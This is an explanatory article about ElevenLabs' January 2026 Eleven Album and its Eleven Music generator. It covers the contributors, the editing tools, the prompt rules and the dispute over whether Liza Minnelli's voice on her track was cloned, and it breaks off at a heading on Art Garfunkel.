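# The Eleven Album: ElevenLabs' AI music release with Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel

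## What ElevenLabs released in January 2026

The Eleven Album is a collection of songs that the AI audio company ElevenLabs released on 21 January 2026. Thirteen contributors made the tracks with Eleven Music, the company's model for generating songs from written instructions. The most famous are Liza Minnelli, the American singer and star of the 1972 film *Cabaret*, and Art Garfunkel, one half of the duo Simon & Garfunkel. Most of the others write or produce music for a living, but they also include a venture capitalist and two "AI music artists".

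ElevenLabs offered the collection as a demonstration that musicians can use AI and keep the rights to their work. Both AI music and musicians' rights were contentious at the time. In November 2025, a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, had reached number one on Billboard's chart of country download sales, according to Meek's *ElevenLabs Just Dropped An AI Music Album Featuring Grammy Legends* (Forbes, 2026). Many musicians objected that AI companies had trained their models on copyrighted songs without permission or payment. Bandcamp, an online music shop, had just banned AI-generated music, according to eWeek's *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (2026). By contrast, Universal and Warner, two of the biggest record companies, had settled their lawsuits against the AI music company Udio in late 2025 and signed licensing deals.

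### The company behind it

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022. The company makes realistic AI voices for games, audiobooks and AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*). Its first product was text-to-speech software, which turns written text into spoken audio. Investors valued the young company at $9 million.

ElevenLabs was valued at $6.6 billion when the album came out, a figure that Publishers Weekly dates to September 2025. Two weeks after the release, the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion, according to Reuters' *ElevenLabs secures $11 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026). In September 2026, employees sold $300 million of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $22 billion, as ElevenLabs (2026) announced in *ElevenLabs reaches $22bn valuation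 after employee tender*. That is the latest settled figure. Bloomberg reported in late November that ElevenLabs was in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation, but the company did not plan to start that round until 2027.

Little of this growth seems to come from music. ElevenLabs credits much of it to conversational agents, AI systems that talk to a business's customers by phone or message, and says enterprise customers now bring in 55% of its revenue. The album comes from a side business of a voice company.

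### A few terms

A user of Eleven Music starts with a written prompt, which might name a genre or mood, or supply lyrics. The model can return a whole song with vocals or only an instrumental arrangement, meaning the song's beat, harmony, instruments and structure. Emily Falvey, a songwriter on the album, generated a track in the style of tropical house, a relaxed kind of dance music, and then wrote her song over it.

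Eleven Music lets users download up to six stems for a track. Stems are separate audio files for individual parts, such as the drums or the vocals. Producers usually prefer them to a single mixed file because they can turn one part down or replace it without changing the others.

A voice clone is an AI model of a particular person's voice that can say or sing words the person never recorded. Laying a singer's real recording over an AI-generated arrangement involves no clone, but listeners cannot always tell a clone from a real recording. Minnelli insists that the voice on her track is her own. Other tracks may differ. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album* cites Billboard's report that AI generated some of the songs entirely, at times with soundalikes of famous people who had agreed to it.

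Music rights apply separately to the composition, which is the song as written, and the recording, which is one performance of it. When a singer covers an old song, she or her label may own the new recording, but the composition still belongs to whoever owned it before. So a promise that an artist "owns" a track made with AI has to cover both, and the artist may have a strong claim to one but a weak claim to the other.

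### The thirteen contributors

ElevenLabs published the same 13 names in its press release and in a blog post, *Introducing The Eleven Album*. The descriptions here draw mostly on that post and the album's web page, *Meet the Eleven Album*, so the achievements are largely as the company presents them.

- Liza Minnelli, 79 at the time, has won an Emmy, a Grammy, an Oscar and a Tony.
- Art Garfunkel, then 84, has eight Grammys to his name in ElevenLabs' count.
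- Michael Feinstein, a singer and pianist with five Grammy nominations, specialises in the Great American Songbook, the standards of Broadway, Hollywood and early jazz.
- Patrick Patrikios has written and produced for Britney Spears, Christina Aguilera and the Backstreet Boys.
- King Willonius, a comedian and musician, made the viral AI song "BBL Drizzy".
- IAMSU! is a rapper and producer from the San Francisco Bay Area who has worked with E-40 and Too $hort.
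- Demitri Lerios composes for film and television, with music on Apple TV+, Netflix and HBO.
- Emily Falvey writes and sings in Nashville, mainly electronic music.
- Sunsetto, a singer, songwriter and producer from Halifax in Canada, mixes indie pop with electronic sounds.
- KondZilla is a Brazilian name in funk and urban music whose YouTube channel has about 40 billion views.
- Chris Lyons produces and DJs, and is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.
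- Kai, an "AI music artist and producer", has released "That's a Vibe" and "Better When It's You".
- Angelbaby, also an "AI music artist", had more than 400,000 monthly listeners on Spotify.

ElevenLabs' album page suggests that "AI music artist" means a fictional performer rather than a person who makes music with AI. It describes Kai as a "virtual anime DJ" and Angelbaby as a "virtual artist trapped in another dimension". Somebody presumably writes the prompts and picks the results, but ElevenLabs names no one behind either character in its launch material. News outlets that reported 13 artists were therefore counting 11 human acts and two fictional ones. This is a little awkward for a project about artists' consent, because only the makers of a fictional singer have anything to consent to.

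Andreessen Horowitz, Lyons's firm, had already invested in ElevenLabs when the album came out. ElevenLabs gave his job title in the press release but left out the investment. He is hardly an outside musician whom the technology won over. ElevenLabs also quoted "Brazilian super-producer Kondzilla" at the launch, but its album page describes a partner director at the KondZilla company who leads branded content and "AI-driven creativity". The track may be the work of that colleague rather than the producer himself.

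### What ElevenLabs claimed for the album

The central claim in ElevenLabs' (2026) press release, *ElevenLabs Inks Deal with Industry Heavyweights to Launch AI Music Album*, is that the project was the first large-scale collaboration between AI and several music artists based on a "creator-first, rights-secure framework", meaning terms that protected the artists' rights.

Whether that is true depends on words that ElevenLabs did not define. It didn't specify how many artists make a collaboration "large-scale" or what conditions a "rights-secure framework" has to meet, so it could rule out a sceptic's earlier example on either ground. The claim also changed as people repeated it. Staniszewski, the chief executive, left out rights and called the project the first large-scale collaboration between artists and AI, which is a much bolder claim. NBC News' *Liza Minnelli is among the artists who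 collaborated* reported the company's claim as the first major AI-generated album made with full permission from human artists. Meek, who kept the original wording, and BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Partners with ElevenLabs on New AI Music Project* also attributed the claim to the company, and none of the three tested it. "First" is best read as marketing. The more useful question is whether the terms protect the artists, which depends on who owns the tracks and where the model's training music came from.

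ElevenLabs said the album demonstrates how artists can expand their range with AI "while maintaining full authorship and commercial rights". It also used the press release to promote its Iconic Marketplace, where companies ask rights holders for permission to use AI versions of famous voices, and announced that several of the album's contributors would join. The Verge's *ElevenLabs made an AI album to plug its music generator* treats the album as marketing for both the music generator and the marketplace. Mashable's *An AI Liza Minnelli is the star of the ‘Eleven Album’* (2026) is harsher and finds the album closer to an advertisement than to "genuine musical expression", though it concedes that Lerios's instrumental could pass for an ordinary film score.

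Most of what the artists said at the launch reached the public through ElevenLabs, the company selling the product. Minnelli's statement about "connection and emotional truth", for instance, appears in the company's press release, and Mashable, NBC News, Consequence, eWeek and BroadwayWorld all repeated it. Their five reports of the statement therefore count as one piece of evidence.

The press release also gives inconsistent figures for the participating artists' combined streams. It says "over 5 billion" near the top, but Staniszewski later says "over 1 billion". Both can technically be true, but neither looks like a real total, because ElevenLabs' album page credits Patrikios alone with more than 5 billion streams, which would leave nothing for Minnelli, Garfunkel and everyone else. Both figures also describe the contributors' past careers and don't measure how many people listened to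 the album.

### How many tracks, and where to hear them

Sources disagree on how many songs the album contains. ElevenLabs gave no number in the press release or the blog post, but it wrote that each contributor "produced a fully original track", which suggests 13. Briefly's *Liza Minnelli defends use of AI on first new song*, a digest of another outlet's article, also describes Minnelli's song as one of 13. However, McQuarrie (2026), in *Renowned Artists Collaborated on The Eleven Album by ElevenLabs*, counted eight the day after the release, and The Daily Beast's *Music Legend, 79, Ends 13-Year Hiatus With AI Song* gives the number as 11.

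The confusion over the number of tracks probably comes largely from how ElevenLabs distributed the music. On Spotify, The Eleven Album was a public playlist, and the artists released their tracks through their own streaming channels so that they would receive the streaming income. Such a playlist grows as each song is released, and at launch it was incomplete. Mashable found "many of the songs" there but had to go to ElevenLabs' website for others, including Minnelli's. A spokesperson promised that all of them would be on Spotify soon. Anyone who counted the songs on the playlist in the first days could easily have counted too few. The Daily Beast's figure is even less reliable, because its article also gives the number of musicians as 11, while ElevenLabs had named 13 contributors. The album's title may have suggested the number 11. The best reading is still 13 tracks, one for each contributor,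 though this is based on ElevenLabs' description rather than a published track list.

ElevenLabs sent listeners to both its own website and Spotify from the first day, and for a while Minnelli's song was on the website but not on Spotify. Consequence's report that ElevenLabs had signed an exclusive partnership with Spotify, and that the album would be available only there, therefore cannot be right as it stands. There is no mention of an exclusive deal in the press release, and Trend Hunter's *AI-Human Music Albums* lists the album as being on "platforms such as Spotify", which implies other services without naming any. One possible explanation is that Spotify was the only streaming service with the collected playlist, while the artists remained free to put their individual songs elsewhere, but ElevenLabs has not confirmed this.

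Sources differ on the names of two contributors. ElevenLabs spelled its film composer's name "Leiros" in the press release and blog post but "Lerios" on the album page. BroadwayWorld used "Leiros", while Mashable and Consequence used "Lerios", which is the likelier spelling. Mashable calls Kai "Kai.wav", after a common type of audio file, and credits the act with the album track "Uno, Dos, Tres". Finding the tracks may require searching for both versions of each name.

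### The second volume

In the press release ElevenLabs called the album a "landmark music series", although in the blog post it was only a "landmark musical release". A second instalment did follow. Eleven Album Vol. 2 came out around 30 April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*, which refers to the January collection as Vol. 1. It accompanied the full launch of ElevenMusic, a streaming service on which listeners can also remix songs. (The near-identical name is unfortunate: Eleven Music, in two words, is the model that generates the songs.)

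Vol. 2 has eight tracks from seven acts: Danger Twins, Justin Love, Kes, Lei Swan, Poison Ivory, Stefano and Skye Louise. None of them is as famous as Minnelli or Garfunkel. Music Business Worldwide says the album focuses on songwriters and producers who had worked behind the scenes on major records. Kes, for example, has credits with Rihanna and Dr. Dre. ElevenLabs curated the songs for its app so that users could change the genre or tempo and build new versions, whereas Vol. 1 had shown what artists could do with the generator. Roahn Hylton, the executive producer of Vol. 2, stressed that "real singers performed the vocals". Listeners had been unsure whether that was true of the January album.

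By June 2026 ElevenLabs had merged the two volumes on its album page, which then listed 20 artists, the original 13 and the seven newcomers. There was no sign of a third volume then, and it is unclear whether one appeared later in the year.

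## How Eleven Music generates and edits a song

Once Eleven Music has turned a prompt into a song, the user can change the lyrics, sections or instruments and generate it again. ElevenLabs released several of the editing tools weeks before the album and others months after it, so which ones the artists could use depends on when they made their tracks.

### When the tools appeared

ElevenLabs launched the Eleven Music model on its website on 5 August 2025 (ElevenLabs, 2025). On 20 August, the company opened the API, which lets developers use the model in their own software, to all paying customers, according to ElevenLabs' *Changelog* (2025). The model was several months old when some coverage of the album called it "newly unveiled" or dated it to December 2025.

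The December date probably comes from a later update. ElevenLabs announced stem separation and inpainting, which regenerates one section of a track and leaves the rest unchanged, on 31 October, according to Blockchain News' *List of AI News about AI audio tools* (2025). On 22 December it announced that users could split songs into two, four or six stems, according to Blockchain News' *AI Stem Separation Technology by ElevenLabs Enables Advanced Song Splitting*. A journalist could easily have mistaken the December announcement for the launch. On 21 November, Anderson (2025) was still presenting the August launch as new in *ElevenLabs Unveils AI-Powered Music Platform, Eleven Music*.

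When the album came out on 21 January 2026, the public could use prompts, composition plans, section-by-section editing, inpainting and stems. ElevenLabs had announced the option to split a track into six stems only a month earlier, so an artist who finished a track in September would have needed other software to separate it. The public could not yet upload reference audio or change genre mid-track, which became possible with Music v2 in May. These dates are for public release, and ElevenLabs may have given its collaborators earlier access.

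### From prompt to composition plan

ElevenLabs' *Music*, a user guide from before the album, advises users to name the song's genre, mood, instruments, tempo and purpose in the prompt. Instead of "rock music", for example, it suggests "Energetic 1980s synth-pop with a driving drum machine beat and male vocals". Users also choose the number of variants and the song's length, which could then be from 10 seconds to five minutes. If the user supplies no lyrics, the model can write them. In November 2025, ElevenLabs raised the prompt limit to 4,100 characters, enough for full lyrics and a detailed description (ElevenLabs, 2025).

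A prompt leaves most of the song's structure to the model. A user who wants the chorus to start at a particular second needs a composition plan, a structured text file that divides the song into sections. In the format for the first version of the model, the plan lists styles to include and avoid for the whole song, then gives each section its own style lists, lyrics and duration. UCloud's *ElevenLabs Music*, a reseller's guide, has an example called "Jazz Evening" that excludes heavy metal from the whole song. It begins with a three-second introduction of piano and light percussion that excludes vocals, followed by a seven-second verse with saxophone, a swing rhythm and one line of lyrics.

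Users don't have to write such a file by hand. The API can draft a plan from an ordinary prompt, and the user can edit the plan before generating any audio. Classmethod, a Japanese developer site, recommends a plain prompt for trying out a mood and a plan for setting the structure and timing. The website offers much the same control without the file. It shows sections as blocks on a timeline, and the user can drag a block to change its length or type new lyrics into it.

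### Changing a song after the first draft

On the website, a user can rewrite a verse, delete a section, add or exclude styles, or type an instruction such as "Make the chorus more energetic". The audio does not change until the user clicks "Generate", and the model then produces a new version of the song.

Regenerating a whole song to fix a small fault is frustrating because the new version may lose something the user liked. Inpainting avoids this by regenerating only the selected section. According to *Eleven Music*, ElevenLabs' announcement of its new editing tools, developers can use inpainting to replace a phrase in the lyrics, extend or shorten a passage, make a loop, or move a song into another style. The same update added exact timestamps for each lyric, which help users match captions or video to the words. Users had created more than eight million songs by then.

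A producer who only needs to fix the balance between the instruments can split the song into stems, which are separate audio tracks, instead of generating anything new. A two-way split separates the vocals from everything else, and a four-way split separates the vocals, drums, bass and remaining instruments. ElevenLabs charged half the cost of generating the song for a two-way split and the full cost for a four-way split.

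Eleven Music's tool makes stems by separating a finished mix into parts, and the API can do the same with an uploaded file. A recording studio usually records or programs each part separately, so it can export clean stems. Separation software can leave traces of one instrument in another's file, so a producer may be able to turn the drums down but not remove them completely.

According to the guide from November 2025, downloads were also limited to MP3 files, which discard some of the sound to save space, but other formats were coming soon. ElevenLabs has since added WAV, the uncompressed format that producers generally prefer.

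In December 2025 ElevenLabs (2025) also added support for fine-tunes to the API. A fine-tune is a version of the model trained further on a chosen set of tracks so that its output sounds more like them. Musicians can make one from their own recordings in about five to ten minutes. This may be more useful to an established artist than any prompt, because it is hard to describe one's own sound in words. ElevenLabs asks for "non-copyrighted tracks you own", which is confusing because musicians normally hold copyright in the recordings they own. It presumably means tracks in which nobody else has rights.

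### What users may not ask for

ElevenLabs restricted prompts from the start. Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* quotes the terms of August 2025, which ban:

- the real or stage name of any artist or songwriter, living or dead
- the title of any song or album
- the name of any record label or music publisher
- enough of a song's lyrics for a reasonable person to see that the user means that song

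The rules also forbid users from prompting the model to imitate a recording artist's voice or likeness in a way that would mislead people. They are meant to stop users from copying existing songs and from passing off a generated singer as a real one. They also protect ElevenLabs, which needs the goodwill of the labels and publishers that license music to it.

The software enforces at least some of this. If a composition plan includes copyrighted material among its styles, the API returns an error and suggests different wording, according to ElevenLabs' *Composition plans*. BrowserAct's *music*, a listing for an add-on that connects AI agents to the model, describes the same response to prompts that refer to specific artists or use copyrighted lyrics.

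A filter that blocks names does little to stop users from imitating a singer by description. They can still specify the decade, genre, instruments and type of voice, as ElevenLabs' own guide encourages. Copyright does not generally protect a style, so a track that merely resembles a singer's work may be legal even if she objects to the resemblance.

Read literally, the terms would also have restricted the artists on the album. Liza Minnelli could not have used her own name in a prompt, since the ban makes no exception for artists who name themselves. A singer also could not have pasted in the lyrics of a Broadway standard to get a new arrangement of it. ElevenLabs could waive its own rules for invited artists.

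### What ElevenLabs has disclosed about the model

Very little is public about how the model works internally. ElevenLabs calls it a "Text to Music model" that handles both everyday language and musical terms, and says it trained the second version only on licensed data. The documentation explains the controls in detail but not the design of the neural network that turns text into sound.

Published text-to-music systems show roughly how this can be done, though Eleven Music may work differently. Their developers first train a network to compress audio into a much shorter sequence of numbers and turn that sequence back into sound. They then train a second network on recordings paired with descriptions, so that it learns which sequences go with which words. Some systems, such as Meta's MusicGen, build the sequence piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. Others, such as Stability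 AI's Stable Audio, start from random noise and remove it in steps, leaving music that fits the description. Both methods involve randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different song each time. A system that removes noise can also fill a gap in a song, which is called inpainting, by starting from noise only in the gap and keeping the surrounding music fixed.

Systems like these usually generate the whole mix at once rather than one instrument after another. If Eleven Music does too, that would explain why it has to separate the stems afterwards.

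### What changed with Music v2

ElevenLabs launched Music v2 on 26 May 2026, according to Wieduwilt's *ElevenLabs launches Music v2 with mid-track genre transitions and section-by-section composition*. The model was available first on the company's website and reached the API in June. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Music v2* says a single song can now move from opera to heavy metal and back, carry fast rap, and include non-musical sound effects. It also promises better inpainting and more reliable singing in languages other than English. These are the company's own claims, and The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* repeats them without testing them.

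A v2 composition plan is an ordered list of up to 30 "chunks", each between three seconds and two minutes long. It no longer includes a separate list of styles for the whole song. Instead, the first chunk sets the genre and tone, so ElevenLabs recommends giving it at least six or seven styles. Another setting controls how closely each chunk follows the music around it. According to ElevenLabs, v2 always enforces section lengths, whereas the first version let users choose whether the model had to keep to them.

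A chunk can also point to audio from an existing song, as ElevenLabs explained when v2 reached the API. A songwriter could write a plan that keeps the old verse, adds a new bridge, and then returns to the old chorus. Inpainting can therefore be written into the plan, but it works only if ElevenLabs stores the song. Enterprise customers who have ElevenLabs retain none of their data cannot save songs for inpainting, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026).

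A paying user can upload about 30 seconds of reference audio, and the model imitates its instruments, tempo, mood and production style in a new piece. ElevenLabs screens each upload for copyrighted music. The feature isn't meant for changing genres, and the company warns that uploading a jazz clip and asking for rap may give poor results. It also doesn't build an accompaniment around an uploaded vocal, so singers have to add their voices elsewhere.

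ElevenLabs gives two different figures for the maximum length of a song. Its general guide gives five minutes, as it did before v2, while its instructions for composition plans allow ten. The longer limit may apply only to songs made from a plan, but the company does not explain the difference. v2 launched with the same MP3 settings as its predecessor, 44.1 kHz at 128 to 192 kilobits per second. A later API update made 48 kHz at 192 kilobits per second the default and allowed bitrates up to 320, which keep more of the original sound.

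The Decoder reported an API price of $0.15 per minute of music. ElevenLabs had just cut its API prices for both versions by up to 50%, so the earlier rate was at most about $0.30. Website users pay in credits. In November 2025, a song generated with the automatic length setting cost the same number of credits whether it ran for two minutes or three. By June 2026, according to ElevenLabs, the charge depended on the song's exact length in seconds.

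In September 2026, the API began accepting Music v2.5, which ElevenLabs says follows prompts more closely and sounds better than v2. The company will remove the first version on 31 January 2027, a year and ten days after the album's release. The dates suggest that the artists used that first version. If they did, nobody will be able to rework their tracks with the same model after it is removed.

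### A worked example

Suppose a songwriter wants a three-minute tropical house backing to sing over, much as Emily Falvey did for the album. She asks the API to draft a 180-second plan for an instrumental with marimba, plucked synthesizer and soft bass at 120 beats per minute. At that speed a bar of four beats lasts two seconds, so a 16-bar verse needs 32 seconds. She edits the plan until the sections fit the song she has in mind:

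| Section | Length | Styles to include | Styles to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 16 seconds | tropical house, 120 BPM, instrumental, marimba, plucked synth, warm, relaxed | vocals, dark |
| Two verses | 32 seconds each | soft bass, light percussion, sparse melody | vocals, busy lead synth |
| Two pre-choruses | 8 seconds each | rising synth, building drums | vocals |
| Two choruses | 32 seconds each | full beat, bright synth hook | vocals, quiet |
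| Ending | 20 seconds | repeating marimba, fade out | vocals, abrupt ending |

She leaves her lyrics out of the plan because the model would sing them. After 40 drafts she has one she likes, except that the second chorus is too crowded. She regenerates that chorus alone and splits the result into four stems. The vocal file should be nearly silent. She loads the other three into her recording software, lowers the drums in the verses, and records her vocals with an ordinary microphone. If the marimba interferes with her melody, she can't easily adjust it alone, because the four-way split puts it in the same file as the synthesizer. She could try the six-way split or regenerate the section with the marimba on the list of styles to avoid.

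Forty three-minute drafts come to 120 minutes of music, which costs $18 at $0.15 per minute. Splitting the chosen draft into four stems would add $0.45 if ElevenLabs still charges as much for that as for one generation, and the new chorus would add a little more. Listening to every draft once would take her two hours. The album's artists did not pay this rate, which dates from four months after the release. They worked with ElevenLabs under their own agreements.

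## Liza Minnelli's dance track and the dispute over her voice

Minnelli's contribution to the album is "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" (some outlets write "Till"), a deep-house dance track on which she doesn't sing. According to eWeek, she repeats the title and the phrase "All eyes on you" over a heavy beat, then finishes with "All eyes on me". Eleven Music generated the arrangement behind her.

The song also advertised Minnelli's memoir, which has the same title and came out on 10 March 2026, seven weeks after the track. She called the track "a tease for my book". According to AARP's *11 Fascinating Things We Learned From Liza Minnelli’s Stunningly Candid New Memoir*, she wrote the memoir with two professional writers and Michael Feinstein, a close friend who also has a track on the album.

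Headlines presented the track as her first song in 13 years. She recorded "A Love Letter from the Times" for the television musical *Smash* in 2013, and her last studio album dates from 2010. Coleman (2026), in *Liza Minnelli defends AI use on first new song in 13 years*, mentions one recording in between, an introduction to the singer Nicolas King's 2021 album *Act One*. The introduction is hardly a song, and the new track only just qualifies as one because it consists of a few spoken phrases over a beat.

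Mashable's reviewer expected a showtune but heard "an obnoxiously generic EDM song" (electronic dance music) that sounded nothing like Minnelli's earlier work. The reviewer thought it was a failed imitation of "Barbra Streisand", a 2010 hit by the dance duo Duck Sauce. The comparison with her earlier work is a little unfair, because Minnelli made a dance-pop album, *Results*, with the Pet Shop Boys in 1989, and she called the new track her first EDM single since that era. However, she sang on *Results* and does not sing on the new track.

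### Who made the track

Neither Minnelli nor ElevenLabs named a producer at the launch or said when and where she recorded her lines. The fullest account is EIN Presswire's *The release aligns with her memoir of the same title* (2026), a press release her publicist issued two days later. In it, Minnelli says she asked her "musical tribe" whether they could use AI without replacing anyone. She then retained musicians and arrangers as consultants, who judged the quality of the music instead of playing it. One has Parkinson's disease and struggles to play, but has no trouble guiding the sound.

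This is a plausible way to work with Eleven Music, since someone has to choose between drafts and decide what to regenerate. But the release omits the consultants' names, how many there were, and who wrote the prompts.

ElevenLabs didn't connect Feinstein with Minnelli's track in its announcement, though he is an obvious candidate for producer. When he interviewed her in July 2024 for Interview's *I Made My Own Lane*, Minnelli said she was recording again and producing with him and Sam Haskell. She said nothing about AI, and Eleven Music didn't launch until a year later. Feinstein made his own track for the album with a different partner.

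The memoir is unlikely to settle the dispute over her voice, because publishers usually finish a book months before it goes on sale. When Minnelli promoted it on Good Morning America, she talked about her sobriety, her fame and her parents.

Mashable wrote that it was "not clear how much involvement she had" in producing the track, and noted that she had largely withdrawn from public life while dealing with health problems. The question is fair, but her health problems are weak evidence that she had little involvement. She had appeared on *RuPaul's Drag Race* the previous April and was preparing her memoir for publication. Recording a few phrases can take only minutes, so it is easy to believe that she spoke them herself, but her voice on the track is little evidence of whether she shaped the rest of it.

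### "Not AI vocals"

Some people suspected that the whole song was a deepfake, an AI imitation of a real person, according to DNA Magazine's *The Internet Asked If Liza Minnelli’s New EDM Track Was A Deepfake*. Listeners had good reason to wonder about the voice, because ElevenLabs became known for synthetic speech, and a few spoken phrases are easier to fake than a sung melody.

Early reports differed on whether Minnelli's vocals were her own. BroadwayWorld described them as authentic on the day of release, but Consequence wrote that it was unclear whether a human or a machine would supply Minnelli's and Garfunkel's voices. Mashable used the phrase "An AI Liza Minnelli" in its headline but never said in the article that anyone had cloned her voice.

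Minnelli replied on Facebook and Instagram on 21 January, the day the album came out. "We used AI arrangements. Not AI vocals," she wrote, adding that "the shout outs are all mine" and that "a few trolls" had not bothered to check. She praised ElevenLabs as a "great company" but said she would not allow it to "create, clone or copy my voice". News outlets presented the post as her answer to a backlash. In it she also announced the song and invited people to dance to it, so any criticism she was answering can only have been hours old.

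The post did not clear up all the confusion. Far Out's *Liza Minnelli's first music in 13 years is an AI dance track* calls the song "made entirely by AI" but then says Minnelli provides her own spoken lines. DNA Magazine accepts that the voice is hers but describes her as singing.

The evidence that the voice is real comes from Minnelli, her representative and her publicist, so it isn't independent. Sophia Noel, who works on ElevenLabs' partnerships, told NBC News that each cloned voice contains a "sonic fingerprint", a sound frequency that works like a watermark and identifies the audio as the company's own. ElevenLabs may be able to check Minnelli's track for that fingerprint and publish the result, although a negative result wouldn't rule out a clone made with other software. Still, it is reasonable to believe Minnelli, because her denial was prompt and specific and none of the outlets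 that covered the suspicion offered evidence against it.

Her denial did not satisfy people who objected to the AI arrangement. ReMIND's *Liza Minnelli Divides Fans With AI in Her First Song* quotes comments on the Instagram post. The singer Paula Abdul congratulated her, and a fan thanked her for using her own voice. The hostile commenters mostly asked why she had used AI when so many musicians and arrangers were available, and few disputed that the voice was hers. "You are not the only artist involved in making your songs," one wrote. Others blamed her team. ReMIND calls the fans "firmly divided", but a few selected comments can't show how many were on each side.

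The publicist's account, in the release, of musicians hired as consultants seems to be a reply to these critics, though it answers them only in part. An arranger paid to judge generated music still has work, but a drummer or violinist who might have played on an ordinary recording earns nothing unless Minnelli hired them as a consultant too.

### Her place on the Iconic Marketplace

Minnelli's statement that she would not let ElevenLabs clone her voice is hard to reconcile with the company's announcement two months earlier. In November 2025, ElevenLabs launched the Iconic Marketplace, its platform for licensing famous voices, and named Minnelli among the people available on it. The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* reported that she had agreed to let the company clone her voice. Only four of the 28 people on the launch list were alive: Minnelli, Garfunkel,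 Caine and the athlete Al Joyner.

The Independent's *Liza Minnelli clarifies how much AI was used in her new song* quotes her refusal and also says she is on the marketplace, but does not note the conflict. Her post does not mention the marketplace.

She may have been talking only about the song. Immediately after the line about cloning, she said that AI had made the arrangement for "this dance track" but not the vocals. The suspicion she was answering was also about the track. But read alone, her refusal covers anything the company might do with her voice.

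Her wording may also have been loose. Marketplace licences need the rights holder's approval for each project, so she might have meant that ElevenLabs could not copy her voice whenever it liked. There may not even have been a marketplace clone of her. The A.V. Club says ElevenLabs replicates a voice after a customer requests it and the parties sign a licence. If nobody had licensed Minnelli's voice by January, she could have been on the list before the company had made a clone for it. The post's breezy tone fits this reading, but there is no direct evidence for it.

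The remaining possibility is that her agreement with ElevenLabs changed. By 24 November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* no longer included her in the marketplace's list of voices. This would be stronger evidence if she were the only one missing, but twelve of the other 27 launch voices had gone too, including Burt Reynolds, Amelia Earhart, Mark Twain, Alan Turing and all eight sports figures. ElevenLabs may have pruned the list, or a group of licences may have ended, so Minnelli's absence may have had nothing to do with her post. The page gives no reason for the removals.

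The timing of her departure doesn't clarify much either. The Independent still described her as part of the marketplace in the week of her post, so if she had already withdrawn, its reporters didn't know. If she left later, her departure can't explain what she wrote in January. There is also little sign of a quarrel. ElevenLabs still listed her among the album's artists in June 2026, and in November the marketplace still offered the voices of her mother and Feinstein, who had not been on the launch list.

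The most likely explanation is that Minnelli overstated her point while defending the track. To settle the question, she or ElevenLabs would have to say what she agreed to in 2025 and whether that agreement is still in force.

### Judy Garland's voice

Minnelli had previously endorsed the cloning of the voice of her mother, Judy Garland. In July 2024 ElevenLabs added AI versions of the voices of Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier to its Reader App, which reads text aloud. Bloomberg's *With AI, Dead Celebrities Are Working Again* (2024) reports that their estates signed with the company that month. In ElevenLabs' *Listen to your favorite books and articles voiced by Judy Garland*, Minnelli, representing the Garland estate, called the technology "spectacular" and said that her family believed it would bring her mother new fans.

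Under the agreement, users could listen to Garland's voice in the app, but ElevenLabs kept it out of the voice library that people use to make content for others. The estates also made sure the voices would not read obscenities, according to Playbill's *Your Next Audio Book Might Be Read by Judy Garland*. ElevenLabs demonstrated Garland's voice with a reading from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

By November 2025 Garland's voice was also on the Iconic Marketplace. In 16 months its use had gone from private listening to possible commercial work, such as advertisements and games. The estate can still turn down any request, but this use is much broader than the one Minnelli publicly welcomed in 2024.

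Far Out, citing Deadline, says that Minnelli came to trust ElevenLabs through the recreation of her mother's voice. This also suggests that she does not object to voice cloning in principle. She could consistently approve a clone of her mother's voice and refuse one of her own, because she can still record and Garland, who died in 1969, cannot. But Garland could not be asked, so her heirs and their representatives had to decide for her, which is weaker consent than a living artist can give.

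### Her argument about ownership

Minnelli's best argument for the project is about who owns the result. In a statement ElevenLabs published at the launch, she said she had watched her parents, Judy Garland and the director Vincente Minnelli, create "wonderful dreams that were owned by other people". MGM, for example, owned *Meet Me in St. Louis*, which they made together.

Film studios and record labels could demand such terms partly because they paid for the orchestras, arrangers and studio time. A singer who couldn't afford these had to give up rights to get them. If Eleven Music can supply an arrangement for a few dollars, a singer no longer needs a label's money to make the recording and has less reason to give up the rights to it. ElevenLabs says the album's artists keep full ownership of their work.

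In the publicist's release, Minnelli says that working without a big label let her and her collaborators take part as equals, and that "everyone is getting paid and receives equity". Session musicians often receive a fee and no share in the recording, so the consultants may have got a better deal than they would have for playing. The release doesn't specify how large the shares are or whether they are in the recording, a company or something else.

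She also argues that artists need new ways to create as they grow older. She was well placed to make that case, since she was 79 and spoke rather than sang on her own record. But she said she worried about the technology's effect on human expression, and that the project had taught her group what they did not want to do with it, though she gave no details.

Cheap home studios had weakened the labels' hold long before AI music, and Eleven Music lowers the cost further. But it isn't what makes the artist an owner, since independent musicians already own recordings they make with human players. The value of owning a track made with Eleven Music also depends partly on whether copyright protects a generated arrangement, which is uncertain.

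The filmmaker Justine Bateman, a critic of generative AI, told Mashable that the first question to ask about such partnerships is how much the company paid. ElevenLabs did not disclose a fee for Minnelli in its launch announcement. A large fee would be a reason to discount Minnelli's enthusiasm, though it wouldn't make her argument wrong.

The claim about her collaborators is the weakest part. Minnelli chose to hire consultants and share the proceeds with them, but the software didn't require it. Another singer could generate the same kind of arrangement without hiring anyone and keep all the proceeds.

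## How Art Garfunkel and the other contributors made their tracks

Minnelli said which part of her track was AI, but most of the other contributors did not. The amount of AI varied widely from song to song. Billboard reported fully generated songs and authorised soundalikes. Consequence also described tracks on which songwriters added their own ideas and voices to AI backing music, but doesn't say which songs were which.

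ElevenLabs also wrote that some artists generated music to write over, while others tried unfamiliar genres or used the model to speed up production. The company said every track contains the artist's "signature voice, style, and musical instincts", which is hard to reconcile with a fully generated song unless an imitation of the artist's voice counts.

### Art Garfunkel's "Authorship"

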